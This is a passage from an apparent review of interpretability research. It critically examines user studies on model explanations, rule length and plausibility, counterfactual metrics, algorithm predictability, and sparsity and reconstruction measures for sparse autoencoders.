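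The fourth experiment tested the overload account on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. To remove the anchor, the researchers no longer asked people to guess the model's prediction. They kept the three-bathroom apartment and added a more unusual one, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The model priced it at $1.14 million. The researchers showed half of the participants a red message above each of these two apartments, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account.

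| Apartment | Effect of visible coefficients without the message | Effect of visible coefficients with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Three bathrooms, 726 square feet | 0.37 standard deviations less correction* | no difference |
| Three bathrooms, 350 square feet | 0.35 standard deviations less correction* | 0.16 less correction |

Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less. They had made no guess to anchor on, so anchoring on such guesses can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the difference vanished for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it shrank from 0.35 to 0.16 and was no longer significant, but that change could easily be due to chance. The message also led people to correct the model more overall, by about a third of a standard deviation.

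These results fit the idea that people overlooked the odd layout, but "overload" may be too strong a word for why they did, because the model on the screen had only two coefficients and a constant. The calculation may have distracted people, or they may have found it persuasive. Someone who reads that every bathroom is worth $350,000 may accept that a third one adds as much as the first. The red message would counter either effect, because it was an instruction both to notice the layout and to allow for it.

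As remedies, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest using a second program to flag unusual cases, having people make their own estimate before seeing the model's, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. The fourth experiment supports flagging unusual cases, and the third is consistent with having people estimate first, but none of the experiments let people show or hide the model's details at will.

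The findings apply to people who judge one case after another. Someone who inspects the model itself may notice errors that they miss. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. An auditor who studies the lender's full rule might likewise notice that it breaks the policy on debt, while a loan officer applying the rule to one file after another might not.

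All four experiments used laypeople, one neighbourhood and one kind of model. The two-feature model may also have seemed crude, because participants could see six facts that it ignored and nobody told them that using these would barely improve its accuracy.

### When people prefer more detail

A lender refusing an applicant with none of the four facts in their favour could give a short reason, "no steady income and no home". That is enough to guarantee refusal because it rules out both routes to approval. The lender could also list all four missing facts. The short reason is simpler when measured by the number of conditions, but the applicant may find the long one more convincing.

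*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* describes two older studies in which people preferred longer explanations. In 1993, Kononenko reported that medical experts had rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred a display that gave every attribute a weight and sorted the attributes into those for and against the conclusion. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson showed 100 students pairs of decision trees and rule sets and asked which of each pair was more understandable. The students favoured the larger models for employment contracts but the smaller ones for prescribing contact lenses.

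Allahyari and Lavesson attributed the difference to prior knowledge. They expected students to know something about employment but little about contact lenses, and suggested that extra steps help readers who can relate them to what they already know. This is plausible, but two datasets can't establish it, because they differ in more than familiarity. The study also recorded only opinions. In *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019) distinguish opinions from errors and time. A student could call the larger employment model more understandable and still make more mistakes with it.

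Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, examined what people had learned, not only their opinions. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight songs a program had recommended for them. They received explanations on paper, and after each song a researcher asked why they thought the program had chosen it.

The explanations varied in soundness and completeness. Soundness is how truthful each part of an explanation is, which is close to what this literature now calls fidelity, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers. The program chose songs by combining 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of those trees, while the less sound ones showed a surrogate, either a single tree or a tree with one question. To vary completeness, the researchers changed how many similar listeners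 an explanation listed and whether it included a flow chart of the whole process and the program's certainty about each song.

| Soundness | Completeness | How participants fared |
|---|---|---|
| High: sample of the real trees | High: 15 listeners, flow chart, certainty | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Medium: one surrogate tree | Medium: 10 listeners, certainty | Mostly among the lowest scores |
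| High: sample of the real trees | Low: 5 listeners | Among the lowest scores |
| Low: surrogate with one question | High: 15 listeners, flow chart, certainty | Mostly lower scores and the three lowest ratings for trust |

In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, the people given the longest explanations understood the program best. The researchers had expected those explanations to overwhelm people and medium ones to strike the best balance. Participants with highly complete explanations named more of the song features that the program used (5.5 on average, against 4.3 for the others) and fewer that it didn't (4.6 against 6.3). They were also more likely to think the explanations were worth the effort.

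Not every addition helped. Only two people mentioned the program's certainty, once each. The flow chart was more useful. Half of those who referred to it correctly described how the program picked artists, a higher share than for any other sheet. Showing the real trees without the context seemed to backfire, since people with the soundest explanations asked more questions and expressed more doubt. But people also lost trust when an explanation was too simple. One participant, whose surrogate repeatedly used loudness as the reason, couldn't see why the program never used energy or anything else.

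With four or five people in each group, these differences are only suggestive. The scoring may also have favoured longer explanations, because it subtracted incorrect statements from correct ones and people with more sheets had more correct things to repeat. The much larger 2026 experiment by Baer and colleagues is better evidence that serious inaccuracies harm understanding.

### Do shorter rules seem more plausible?

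*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* distinguishes comprehensibility, or how accurately people can apply a model, from plausibility, or how readily they accept it. Short rules are easier to use. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, people answered faster when explanations had fewer lines and concepts, and in a study by Lumadjeng and colleagues, readers rated short rules as easier to understand. Neither result shows that people find short rules more believable.

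To test this, the researchers asked 258 online workers to compare rules that a program had learned from data on four topics. They used 158 pairs, each with a short rule and a long one that covered a similar number of cases and were about equally accurate. In one pair, the short rule classified a mushroom as edible by its smell alone, while the long rule used four features: broad gills, a smooth stalk, a single ring and brown spores. The workers marked their preferences on a five-step scale, from strongly preferring one rule to strongly preferring the other. The researchers reported the results in 2018.

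The table gives Kendall's tau between the difference in length and the preference. A positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Topic | Judgments | Tau | Tau after a check on the meaning of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 (p < 0.001) | 0.28 (p < 0.001) |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 (p = 0.002) | −0.03 (p = 0.62) |
| Traffic accidents | 408 | 0.05 (p = 0.23) | not reported |
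| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 (p = 0.84) | not reported |

People did not favour shorter rules on any topic, and on two they favoured longer ones. The strongest result, for mushrooms, is less secure than its p-value suggests, because the questions used only ten pairs of rules, each judged 25 times, and the analysis treated all 250 answers as independent. If three or four of the long mushroom rules sounded convincing for reasons other than their length, they could have produced most of the correlation.

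The researchers looked to psychology for explanations, beginning with the conjunction fallacy. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described to participants a woman called Linda who had been active in social causes as a student. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of participants chose it. People judge likelihood by resemblance, and the added detail makes the second option resemble Linda more closely.

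Long rules may appeal to people for a similar reason, but the two cases are only loosely alike. In the Linda problem, the extra detail is part of the claim, so it can only make the claim less probable. In a rule, the extra conditions limit which cases the claim covers. If a lender's model approves every applicant with a steady income and low debt, but only some of all those with a steady income, then "applicants with a steady income and low debt get loans" is true of a higher percentage of the applicants it covers than "applicants with a steady income get loans". It is therefore not a mistake to prefer the longer rule in this case.

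People may also have preferred longer rules because they misread "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means he invited both groups, not only the colleagues who were also friends. Someone who reads a rule this way will think each added condition makes it cover more cases. The researchers repeated the experiment with extra screening questions that required reading "and" strictly. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and weakened for mushrooms. However, the screening removed 31% and 44% of candidates on the two topics, compared with 11% and 13% before. The remaining participants may have been more careful in general, so the change in preferences may not be due to how they read "and".

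Three further experiments looked at features of the rules other than length:

- **Accuracy and sample size.** The researchers told people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule was right about 518 of 995 films (52%) and a longer one about 29 of 55 (53%). The second percentage is much less reliable because it comes from so few films. People favoured rules with higher percentages (tau = 0.24) but paid no attention to the number of films (−0.08). Since adding conditions often raises a rule's accuracy on fewer cases, this habit would favour longer rules.
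- **Relevance.** Other workers rated how relevant each condition seemed. For cities, people preferred the rule whose single most relevant condition scored higher (tau = 0.31). A longer rule has more chances to include one such condition. However, padding can also do harm, because weak evidence for a conclusion sometimes makes people believe it less.
- **Recognition.** People tend to value what they have heard of, so they might prefer rules that mention well-known things. The researchers estimated how well known each condition was from links between Wikipedia articles, but found no clear relationship with preference.

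The results suggest that people respond more to what the conditions say than to how many there are. Participants had no stake in the answer, and the researchers told them they didn't have to check whether the rules were correct, so many answers were probably first impressions. A loan officer who had to defend a decision might examine the evidence more carefully.

### Computed scores and ratings of counterfactuals

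The studies of rules and recommendations are old and mostly small. More recently, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared computed scores for counterfactual explanations with people's opinions of them in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* They had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals for predictions of whether a mushroom was poisonous, whether a patient had heart disease, and which of seven obesity levels a person belonged to. Each participant saw 12 explanations, with the changed features highlighted, and judged whether the prediction was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying.

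Liedeker and colleagues then computed seven measures for each counterfactual:

| Measure | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | Number of features that changed |
| Proximity | Total size of the changes |
| Closeness | Average distance from the changed case to its nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | How strongly two separately trained models assign the changed case to the new class |
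| Trust score | How much nearer the changed case is to examples of its new class than to any other class |
| Completeness | Share of the five most important features' total importance that belongs to changed features |

The trust score is a ratio of distances:

$$\text{trust score}(x')=\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{pred}}}$$

where $x'$ is the changed case, $d_{\text{pred}}$ is its average distance to the three nearest training examples of the class the model now predicts, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same distance for the nearest other class. If the lender's counterfactual turned a refused applicant into one who was at a distance of 1 from similar approved applicants and 2 from similar refused ones, its trust score would be 2. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with how much people trust the explanation.

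Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the average of the five ratings (r = 0.31), and it accounted for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1, including the one for sparsity, the usual measure of a counterfactual's simplicity.

The correlations also differed by topic. For mushrooms, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, diversity, the trust score and completeness correlated positively with several ratings (0.37 to 0.52). For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

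The direction of these correlations is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), so lower numbers are better. Liedeker and colleagues take the negative correlations for mushrooms to mean that people preferred fewer and smaller changes, which is right only if they reversed the scale first. They don't say that they did, and their table of average ratings seems to use the original scale. Understandability has the lowest average, 1.87, which means "mostly yes" on the original scale but would mean that people found the explanations hard to understand if the scale were reversed.

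If the correlations also use the original scale, the conclusions reverse. People would have preferred mushroom counterfactuals with more changes, and explanations with higher trust scores would have received worse ratings overall. This study is therefore not safe to cite as evidence that people like or dislike sparse counterfactuals. The measures behave inconsistently under either coding, since diversity correlated with the ratings in opposite directions for mushrooms and obesity.

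The study also had little power to detect modest correlations. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per topic, it had an 80% chance of finding a correlation only if the true value was at least 0.5. Liedeker and colleagues argue that this is enough for their purpose, because a measure that could stand in for human judgment should correlate strongly with it. This is reasonable for ruling out a near-perfect proxy, but the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 on one topic. The significant results for single topics also call for caution, because seven measures, six ratings and three topics make 126 correlations, and about six of those would be significant by chance alone.

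The ratings themselves may be part of the problem. Participants agreed poorly with one another, and the 85 explanations' average ratings differed little, with a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a four-point scale. Much of that variation was noise, so no computed measure could predict the ratings well.

Liedeker and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from every possible combination of the seven measures. Most of the models did worse than always guessing the average rating. The best model they highlight explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but they picked it from 127 combinations, so that figure probably overstates how well the measures predict satisfaction. Predictions usually got worse once a model used more than three or four measures. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that the measures don't complement one another, but a model with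 seven inputs and fewer than 30 examples tends to fit noise even when every input is informative.

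## What size counts leave out: familiar concepts and recognisable structure

The computation needed to produce an answer can differ greatly from the thought a person needs to predict it. Suppose a lender approved every applicant whose surname had an even number of letters. The rule has one condition and a program could apply it in a few steps, but a loan officer who saw only past decisions would probably never discover it. A large language model asked to pick out posts about politics uses billions of parameters, yet most people could predict its answers because they know what politics is.

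Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, distinguish computational simplicity from cognitive simplicity. Counts of rules, leaves or operations mostly measure computational simplicity, and they treat all features alike even though some mean much more to a reader than others. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue from their experience of building machine learning systems that even a simple regression can be impossible to understand if its features mean nothing to the people using it.

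*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* gives examples from a 2012 study of rules about the quality of life in cities. People gave high ratings to the rule that cities which have hosted the Summer Olympics have a high quality of life. They gave low ratings to a rule about cities with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000. Anyone could apply either rule, but only the first mentions something people readily connect with a good place to live. The highly rated examples also had one condition each, while the low-rated ones had two, so length may have contributed, but the later crowdsourced experiment on the same topic found no preference for shorter rules.

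### Three conditions for a predictable algorithm

Popowski and colleagues propose that people can accurately predict what an algorithm will do if, and only if, it meets three conditions:

- The concept behind it is familiar enough to come to mind when a person sees the results. Someone looking at a social media feed readily thinks of likes, but not of how many bananas each author ate that day.
- Its behaviour forms a single idea. "Pictures of dogs" is one idea, while "pictures of these ten breeds" is not if the breeds have nothing in common.
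- It applies the idea as the person would. A program that often mistakes cats for dogs fails this condition, and so does one that ranks jokes by a sense of humour the person doesn't share.

They call these conditions availability, compactness and alignment. Each corresponds to a step in working out an unfamiliar system: noticing what matters, combining it into an idea, and using the idea to make predictions. Compactness builds on the idea of cognitive chunks, which slowed readers in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. What counts as one chunk depends on the reader. "Posts that are legal under US hate speech law" may be a single idea to a free speech specialist and a long list of exceptions to everyone else, but a count of conditions would be the same for both.

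### Predicting how a feed ranks posts

To test the theory, Popowski and colleagues recruited 1,250 people online and assigned each to one of 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. Participants first studied a feed for at least a minute. The feed showed posts from the top and bottom eighths of the algorithm's ranking, with their text, date and numbers of likes, views, replies and retweets. The researchers did not tell participants what the algorithm was.

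Participants then saw pairs of new posts, one from the top eighth and one from the bottom eighth, and predicted which the algorithm would rank higher. They answered 10 practice questions with feedback and 30 test questions without it. Guessing would be right half the time.

People predicted the five algorithms that met all three conditions with an average accuracy of 85%, compared with 54% for the 20 that failed at least one. The lowest accuracy for an algorithm that met all the conditions was 79.6%, and the highest for one that didn't was 61.6%. The table shows six of the algorithms.

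| Ranking | How the computer does it | Condition it fails | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Reads a number | None | At least 79.6% |
| Best writing | GPT-4o, a large language model, rates each post | None | At least 79.6% |
| Most first-person pronouns | Counts words such as "I" | Familiar concept | 60% or less |
| Most about time | GPT-4o rates each post | Familiar concept | Just over 60% |
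| Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views | Simple arithmetic | Single idea | 60% or less |
| Most likes, with some positions swapped at random | Reads a number, then shuffles | Applied as a person would | Just over 60% |

Computational complexity predicted these results poorly. People did well with a second GPT-4o ranking, which favoured posts presenting facts over posts presenting opinions, and with a deep-learning model that ranked posts by toxicity. They did badly when the algorithm counted pronouns or calculated the share of commas in a post's punctuation. But GPT-4o's ranking by relevance to time was also hard to predict, so using a language model doesn't by itself make a feed predictable. In the statistical analysis, only the combination of all three conditions had a significant effect on accuracy, while no single condition or pair did.

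The main difficulty was finding the rule. After the test, participants described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers scored how closely each description matched the actual algorithm. People with fully correct descriptions had predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 55% for those whose descriptions were completely wrong. Only 133 of the 1,250 participants gave a description that matched closely or fully, and 125 of those were in the five groups whose algorithms met all the conditions. Many of the others described rules based on what the screen displayed. When the algorithm ignored likes, views, replies and retweets, 44% of participants still thought it used them.

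This makes the task very different from the experiments of Lage and colleagues, in which people could see the rules. Someone who knew that a feed ranked posts by first-person pronouns could count the pronouns. A short explanation could therefore remove what made this algorithm so hard to predict, and the number of conditions in the rule would matter again. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge that designers can make a concept more available by pointing it out.

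### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

Popowski and colleagues decided for themselves whether each algorithm met each condition, giving a yes or no and a short published justification. For example, they judged commas unavailable because the proportion of commas doesn't stand out and seldom comes to mind in connection with social media. This justification is convincing, but they had picked algorithms that clearly met or failed each condition, and they describe some of them as contrived. The large gap in accuracy therefore shows that the theory works for clear cases. Real feeds combine many signals, and two people applying the theory might disagree about whether a particular combination is a single idea.

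An earlier version of the study included an algorithm that ranked posts by likes divided by views. The researchers had judged that this rule was not a single idea, but people predicted its output significantly better than chance. The researchers found that many people had used other cues that happened to give the right answers. In a follow-up study, they chose posts for which those cues didn't work, and accuracy fell. They then dropped the algorithm from the main experiment, partly because a rule with two features was in a "gray-area" for compactness. The follow-up supports their explanation, but dropping the algorithm also removed a case that had challenged the theory. It remains unclear which rules count as compact, since the researchers give Reddit's original formula, upvotes minus downvotes, as an example of a compact rule, and it also uses two features.

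Misleading cues also affected the main experiment. Two people assigned to the pronoun algorithm made almost perfect predictions by ranking 15- to 17-day-old posts lower. Someone assigned to the writing-quality algorithm could have scored 85% by always choosing the less toxic post, which is about what people averaged with the algorithms that met all the conditions. High accuracy with this algorithm is therefore weak evidence that people recognised good writing.

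People could also do poorly when a useful cue was available. Using retweets alone reproduced 82% of the decisions made by the formula that combined likes, retweets and views. Retweets are visible and familiar, and ordering posts by them is a single idea, but people's accuracy with this algorithm was at most 60%. The formula subtracts retweets, so posts with few of them presumably tended to come first, and people may not have expected a feed to work that way. If so, whether an algorithm meets the conditions depends on both the features it uses and what people expect of it.

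The third condition is partly true by definition. If an algorithm swaps some posts at random, nobody can predict those swaps, however well they understand the rest. But when the researchers added noise, people also often failed to find the underlying rule. One participant first thought, correctly, that the feed favoured news over opinion, but gave up the idea when it didn't fit some of the examples.

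Nobody has yet shown that the conditions can be computed in advance. Popowski and colleagues suggest three measures that they did not use:

- For familiarity, ask people what rules a feed might follow and count how often they mention the algorithm's features.
- For compactness, find the length of the shortest description of what the algorithm is meant to do.
- For alignment, compare the algorithm's output with people's own judgments of the same posts.

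The first and third measures require human participants. The second could be automatic, but its result depends on the language used for the description. For example, "Rank by writing quality" is four words in English but an enormous program when written as the calculations of a neural network. A program can also estimate familiarity, but the estimates from Wikipedia links did not predict which rules people preferred.

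Even a reliable measure of all three conditions would predict only one kind of understanding, because the experiment compared posts from opposite ends of the ranking, where a rough idea of the algorithm is often enough. Popowski and colleagues note that a casual user may need to know only that a feed ranks popular posts higher and inappropriate ones lower. But a person who posts about past self-harm to find others in recovery needs to know exactly which posts the algorithm treats as inappropriate. The researchers also expect that people often need to know how an algorithm works internally to spot its errors.

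### Equally good solutions that are not equally easy to follow

The arrangement of a solution can also affect how easy it is to understand, even when its size stays almost the same. A hospital that assigns patients to nurses has to fit different amounts of care into limited working hours. This is a packing problem, with patients as the items and nurses as the bins, and it often has several equally good solutions. In *Unpacking Interpretability*, Pegler, Jäkel and colleagues (2026) studied which of these solutions people find easier to understand.

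Pegler and colleagues used problems with 7 to 9 items and 4 to 6 bins, where the aim was to pack as much as possible without overfilling any bin. Participants first solved seven problems themselves. They then saw 25 pairs of solutions and chose the solution in each pair that was easier to understand. In nearly all pairs, the two solutions were equally good and solved the same problem. The main analysis covers 1,668 choices by 73 people. The researchers used three measures to predict these choices.

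The first is distance from a familiar method. A program solves the problem greedily. It starts with the largest bin, repeatedly adds the largest item that still fits, and moves to the next bin when nothing more fits. The distance is the number of assignments that must be removed or added to turn the greedy solution into the one being compared with it. Suppose there are bins of size 10 and 6, and items of size 6, 5, 4 and 1. The greedy method puts 6 and 4 in the large bin and 5 and 1 in the small one. Another perfect solution puts 5, 4 and 1 in the large bin and 6 in the small one. Three items have changed bins, so three assignments must be removed and three added, for a distance of 6.

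The second measure describes the make-up of the bins. It gives each bin a score for how surprising its contents are:

$$L=-\bigl[\ln p(N)+\ln p(C\mid N)+\ln p(E\mid N)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of items in the bin, $C$ describes how their sizes compare, and $E$ is the share of the bin that is empty. The formulas for the probabilities $p$ are meant to give low scores to bins that hold few items and are almost full or almost empty. The solution's score is the average of its bins' scores.

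The third measure is visual order, or how far the display departs from sorting the bins and items by size. For a list $a$ of sizes, the disorder is

$$d(a)=1-\max\bigl(|\tau_{\text{asc}}(a)|,\,|\tau_{\text{desc}}(a)|\bigr)$$

where the two values of Kendall's tau compare the list with ascending and descending order. The score for the whole display averages the disorder of the bins and the items, weighted by how many there are of each. If the four items appear in the order 6, 4, 5, 1, five of the six pairs are in descending order and one isn't. Tau is then 0.67 and the disorder 0.33. With the two bins in order, the display scores 0.22. Sorting the items would reduce this to 0 without changing the solution.

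The table shows what happened when one solution was more complex than the other by one standard deviation of the differences between pairs. The exploratory study was an earlier experiment with 73 other people.

| Measure | Fall in the odds of choosing the more complex solution | Fall in the exploratory study |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the greedy method | 27% | 33% |
| Make-up of the bins | 21% | 14% |
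| Visual order | 31% | 41% |

All three effects were statistically significant in both studies. In the main study, they corresponded to falls of 6 to 9 percentage points in the probability of choosing the more complex solution, from about 45%. The effect of the greedy method suggests that people find a solution easier to understand when they can see how someone might have arrived at it. The researchers also checked whether people simply liked the diagonal pattern that greedy solutions often form on the screen. That pattern had no reliable effect in the main study, although it did in the exploratory one.

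The measures were much less successful at predicting individual choices, together explaining about 8% of the variation. Pegler and colleagues compare this with a ceiling of 88%, the share of participants who answered three linked comparisons consistently, so that anyone who preferred solution X to Y and Y to Z also preferred X to Z. But someone who chose at random would pass this check 75% of the time, so the true ceiling may be much lower. Participants also differed from one another, and by the study's estimates about a quarter of them leaned towards the solution with more complex bins.

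The measure of the bins' make-up also depended on earlier human choices, because the researchers adjusted its settings for the main study to fit the exploratory participants' preferences. This changed what it measured. Each extra item added about 3.8 to a bin's score in the exploratory version but only 0.04 in the refitted one. Having items of equal size made a bin count as simpler in the exploratory version, whereas having one dominant item made it count as slightly simpler in the refitted one. The test on new participants was fair, but a developer could not have derived the refitted version from the original idea alone.

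There is little evidence that the preferred solutions were easier to use. Participants chose slightly faster, by about 4% per standard deviation, when the two solutions differed more in their distance from the greedy method. The other two measures had no reliable effect on speed in the main study, and none of the three predicted which solution people looked at longer. People might also call a tidy solution easier to understand because it looks nicer. Pegler and colleagues suggest that future studies ask people to find errors in a solution or adapt it to new requirements. Sorting the display doesn't make a solution any worse, and software could choose the more familiar of two equally good solutions.

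### Concepts that don't fit the picture

A short explanation is also of little use if it uses the wrong concepts. This can happen with concept bottleneck models, image classifiers that first score an image for concepts such as "black wings" and then choose a class from a weighted sum of the scores. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes earlier findings that, with enough concepts, such a model can be as accurate with random words as with meaningful ones. The weighted sum can recover the information that the underlying network used, whatever the concepts are called.

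Using fewer concepts weakens this effect, which is a good reason to measure sparsity. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* proposes counting the concepts that contribute to each decision instead of the model's non-zero weights. This count is closer to what a reader has to go through, but it doesn't show whether the concepts are present in the image.

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, combine sparsity with a check on the concepts themselves. Their score is the harmonic mean of three quantities:

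$$\text{Clarity}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{S}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{A}}$$

$S$ is sparsity, the share of available concepts that are inactive for an image. $P$ is precision, the share of active concepts that people marked as present in the image. $A$ is the model's accuracy at choosing the class. A harmonic mean is low whenever any of its parts is low, so a model can't make up for wrong concepts by being accurate or sparse.

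The table shows three of the models tested on photographs of 200 bird species, with 312 possible concepts. One learned to recognise concepts from human labels. The other two relied on CLIP, a general model that measures how well a text matches an image.

| Model | Active concepts per image | Precision | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on concept labels | about 11 | 54% | 77.5% | 0.72 |
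| CLIP, few concepts | about 8 | 18% | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| CLIP, many concepts | about 51 | 15% | 83.2% | 0.33 |

More than four in five of the concepts used by the sparsest of these models were wrong, although it would score best on a count of concepts. The most accurate model had the lowest precision. For a photograph of a cactus wren, it activated 27 concepts, two of them correct, while the model trained on labels activated 12, six of them correct.

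Sparsity has little influence on these Clarity scores. With 10 of the 312 concepts active, sparsity is 0.97, and with 30 active it is 0.90. If the first model used 30 concepts instead of 10 and nothing else changed, its Clarity would fall only from 0.717 to 0.705, although a reader would have three times as many concepts to go through.

Panousis and Marcos tested Clarity with 50 participants. Each participant saw 30 images, along with the concepts a model had used and how much each concept had contributed. Participants judged whether the model had classified the image correctly, on a scale from −2 (almost sure it was wrong) to 2 (almost sure it was right). The researchers called the average rating "trust" and compared it with the computed scores of eight models.

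| Score | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Precision alone | 0.94 |
| Sparsity alone | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Accuracy alone | −0.47 (not significant) |

Clarity had the highest correlation with trust, but with only eight models the difference between 0.97 and 0.94 means little. Clarity without sparsity had the same correlation. The models also fell into two groups: those trained on concept labels had an average trust of 0.79 and an average Clarity of 0.56, while those based on CLIP averaged −0.03 and 0.25. Any score that separated these groups would have correlated strongly with trust.

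Trust here means believing that the model was right, and Panousis and Marcos do not report how often that belief was correct. If anything, people trusted the less accurate models more. The test therefore shows that people find a model more believable when its concepts match the picture, but it does not show that they can tell the model's correct answers from its mistakes.

Precision also requires people to label the concepts in every image. Panousis and Marcos chose their datasets because they already had these labels, and they offer only suggestions for estimating precision without them.

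## Sparsity and reconstruction as measures for features inside neural networks

A concept bottleneck model starts from a list of concepts that people wrote. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what an ordinary network computes internally, have no such list and must first find the concepts in the network's activity. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which they usually judge by the same two proxies that other researchers apply to rules and heatmaps. They measure fidelity by how well the autoencoder reconstructs the network's activity, and simplicity by how few features are active. In this field, a "feature" is a pattern in the network's internal activity, not an input such as income.

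### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction, a particular mixture of neurons, and the directions overlap. The features mostly don't interfere with each other because only a few are active at once.

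A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its two steps:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list $f(x)$, which holds one strength for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and a feature "fires" when its strength is above zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat x$. Training minimises the loss

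$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\lambda\|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths and multiplies the sum by $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ leads to fewer active features. Some designs control the number of active features more directly. TopK keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature.

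Suppose the lender used a neural network with a layer of two neurons, the first responding to income and the second to low debt. An applicant produces the activations (3, 4), and the autoencoder can use the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct the activations exactly by using the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or the third alone at strength 5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.7 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the sparser solution, whose single combined feature hides the fact that the layer keeps income and debt separate.

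*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) describes earlier work on a similar effect in language models, "feature absorption", in which a feature for mathematics fails to fire on algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead. One fewer feature is active as a result, but anyone who reads the first feature as "mathematics" will be wrong about algebra.

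### Sparsity against reconstruction

The usual measure of sparsity is $L_0$, the average number of features that fire at once:

$$L_0=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\|f(x)\|_0\bigr]$$

$L_0$ is the same kind of count that researchers apply to attributions for single predictions, but the numbers are much larger here. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders that expand 2,304 activations from a small Google model into 73,728 features, with an $L_0$ between 80 and 320.

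Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations:

$$\text{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|x-\hat x\|_2^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2\bigr]}$$

This is the R-squared that researchers use for surrogates, applied to activations, so a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A small error in the activations can still do a lot of damage if later layers depend on the part that is wrong. Loss recovered tests for this by putting the reconstruction back into the language model and measuring how well the model still predicts the next word:

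$$\text{LR}=1-\frac{\ell(\hat x)-\ell(x)}{\ell(0)-\ell(x)}$$

Here $\ell(x)$ is the model's prediction loss with its own activations, $\ell(\hat x)$ is the loss with the reconstruction, and $\ell(0)$ is the loss with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.4 and 7.0, the loss recovered is 90%, even though the rise from 3.0 to 3.4 means that the model typically gives the correct word about a third less probability. The score is high because setting a whole layer to zero damages the model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction does well by comparison.

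Allowing fewer active features generally makes reconstruction worse. Researchers therefore train several autoencoders with different values of $L_0$ and plot reconstruction against sparsity. One design counts as better than another if its curve is higher, because it reconstructs better with the same number of active features.

The curve's shape depends on the measure of reconstruction. He and colleagues compared autoencoders with an $L_0$ of 80 and 160 on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Doubling the number of active features made little difference to explained variance but generally improved the model's next-word predictions. Someone who looked only at explained variance would conclude that the sparser autoencoders lost almost nothing.

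The curve also doesn't show how many active features a person can cope with. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, justify sparsity by arguing that people couldn't use an explanation with a thousand terms, even if each term were clear. That is plausible, but 80 terms are also far more than anyone can hold in mind, and none of these comparisons tested whether people do better with 80 than with 160.

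### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

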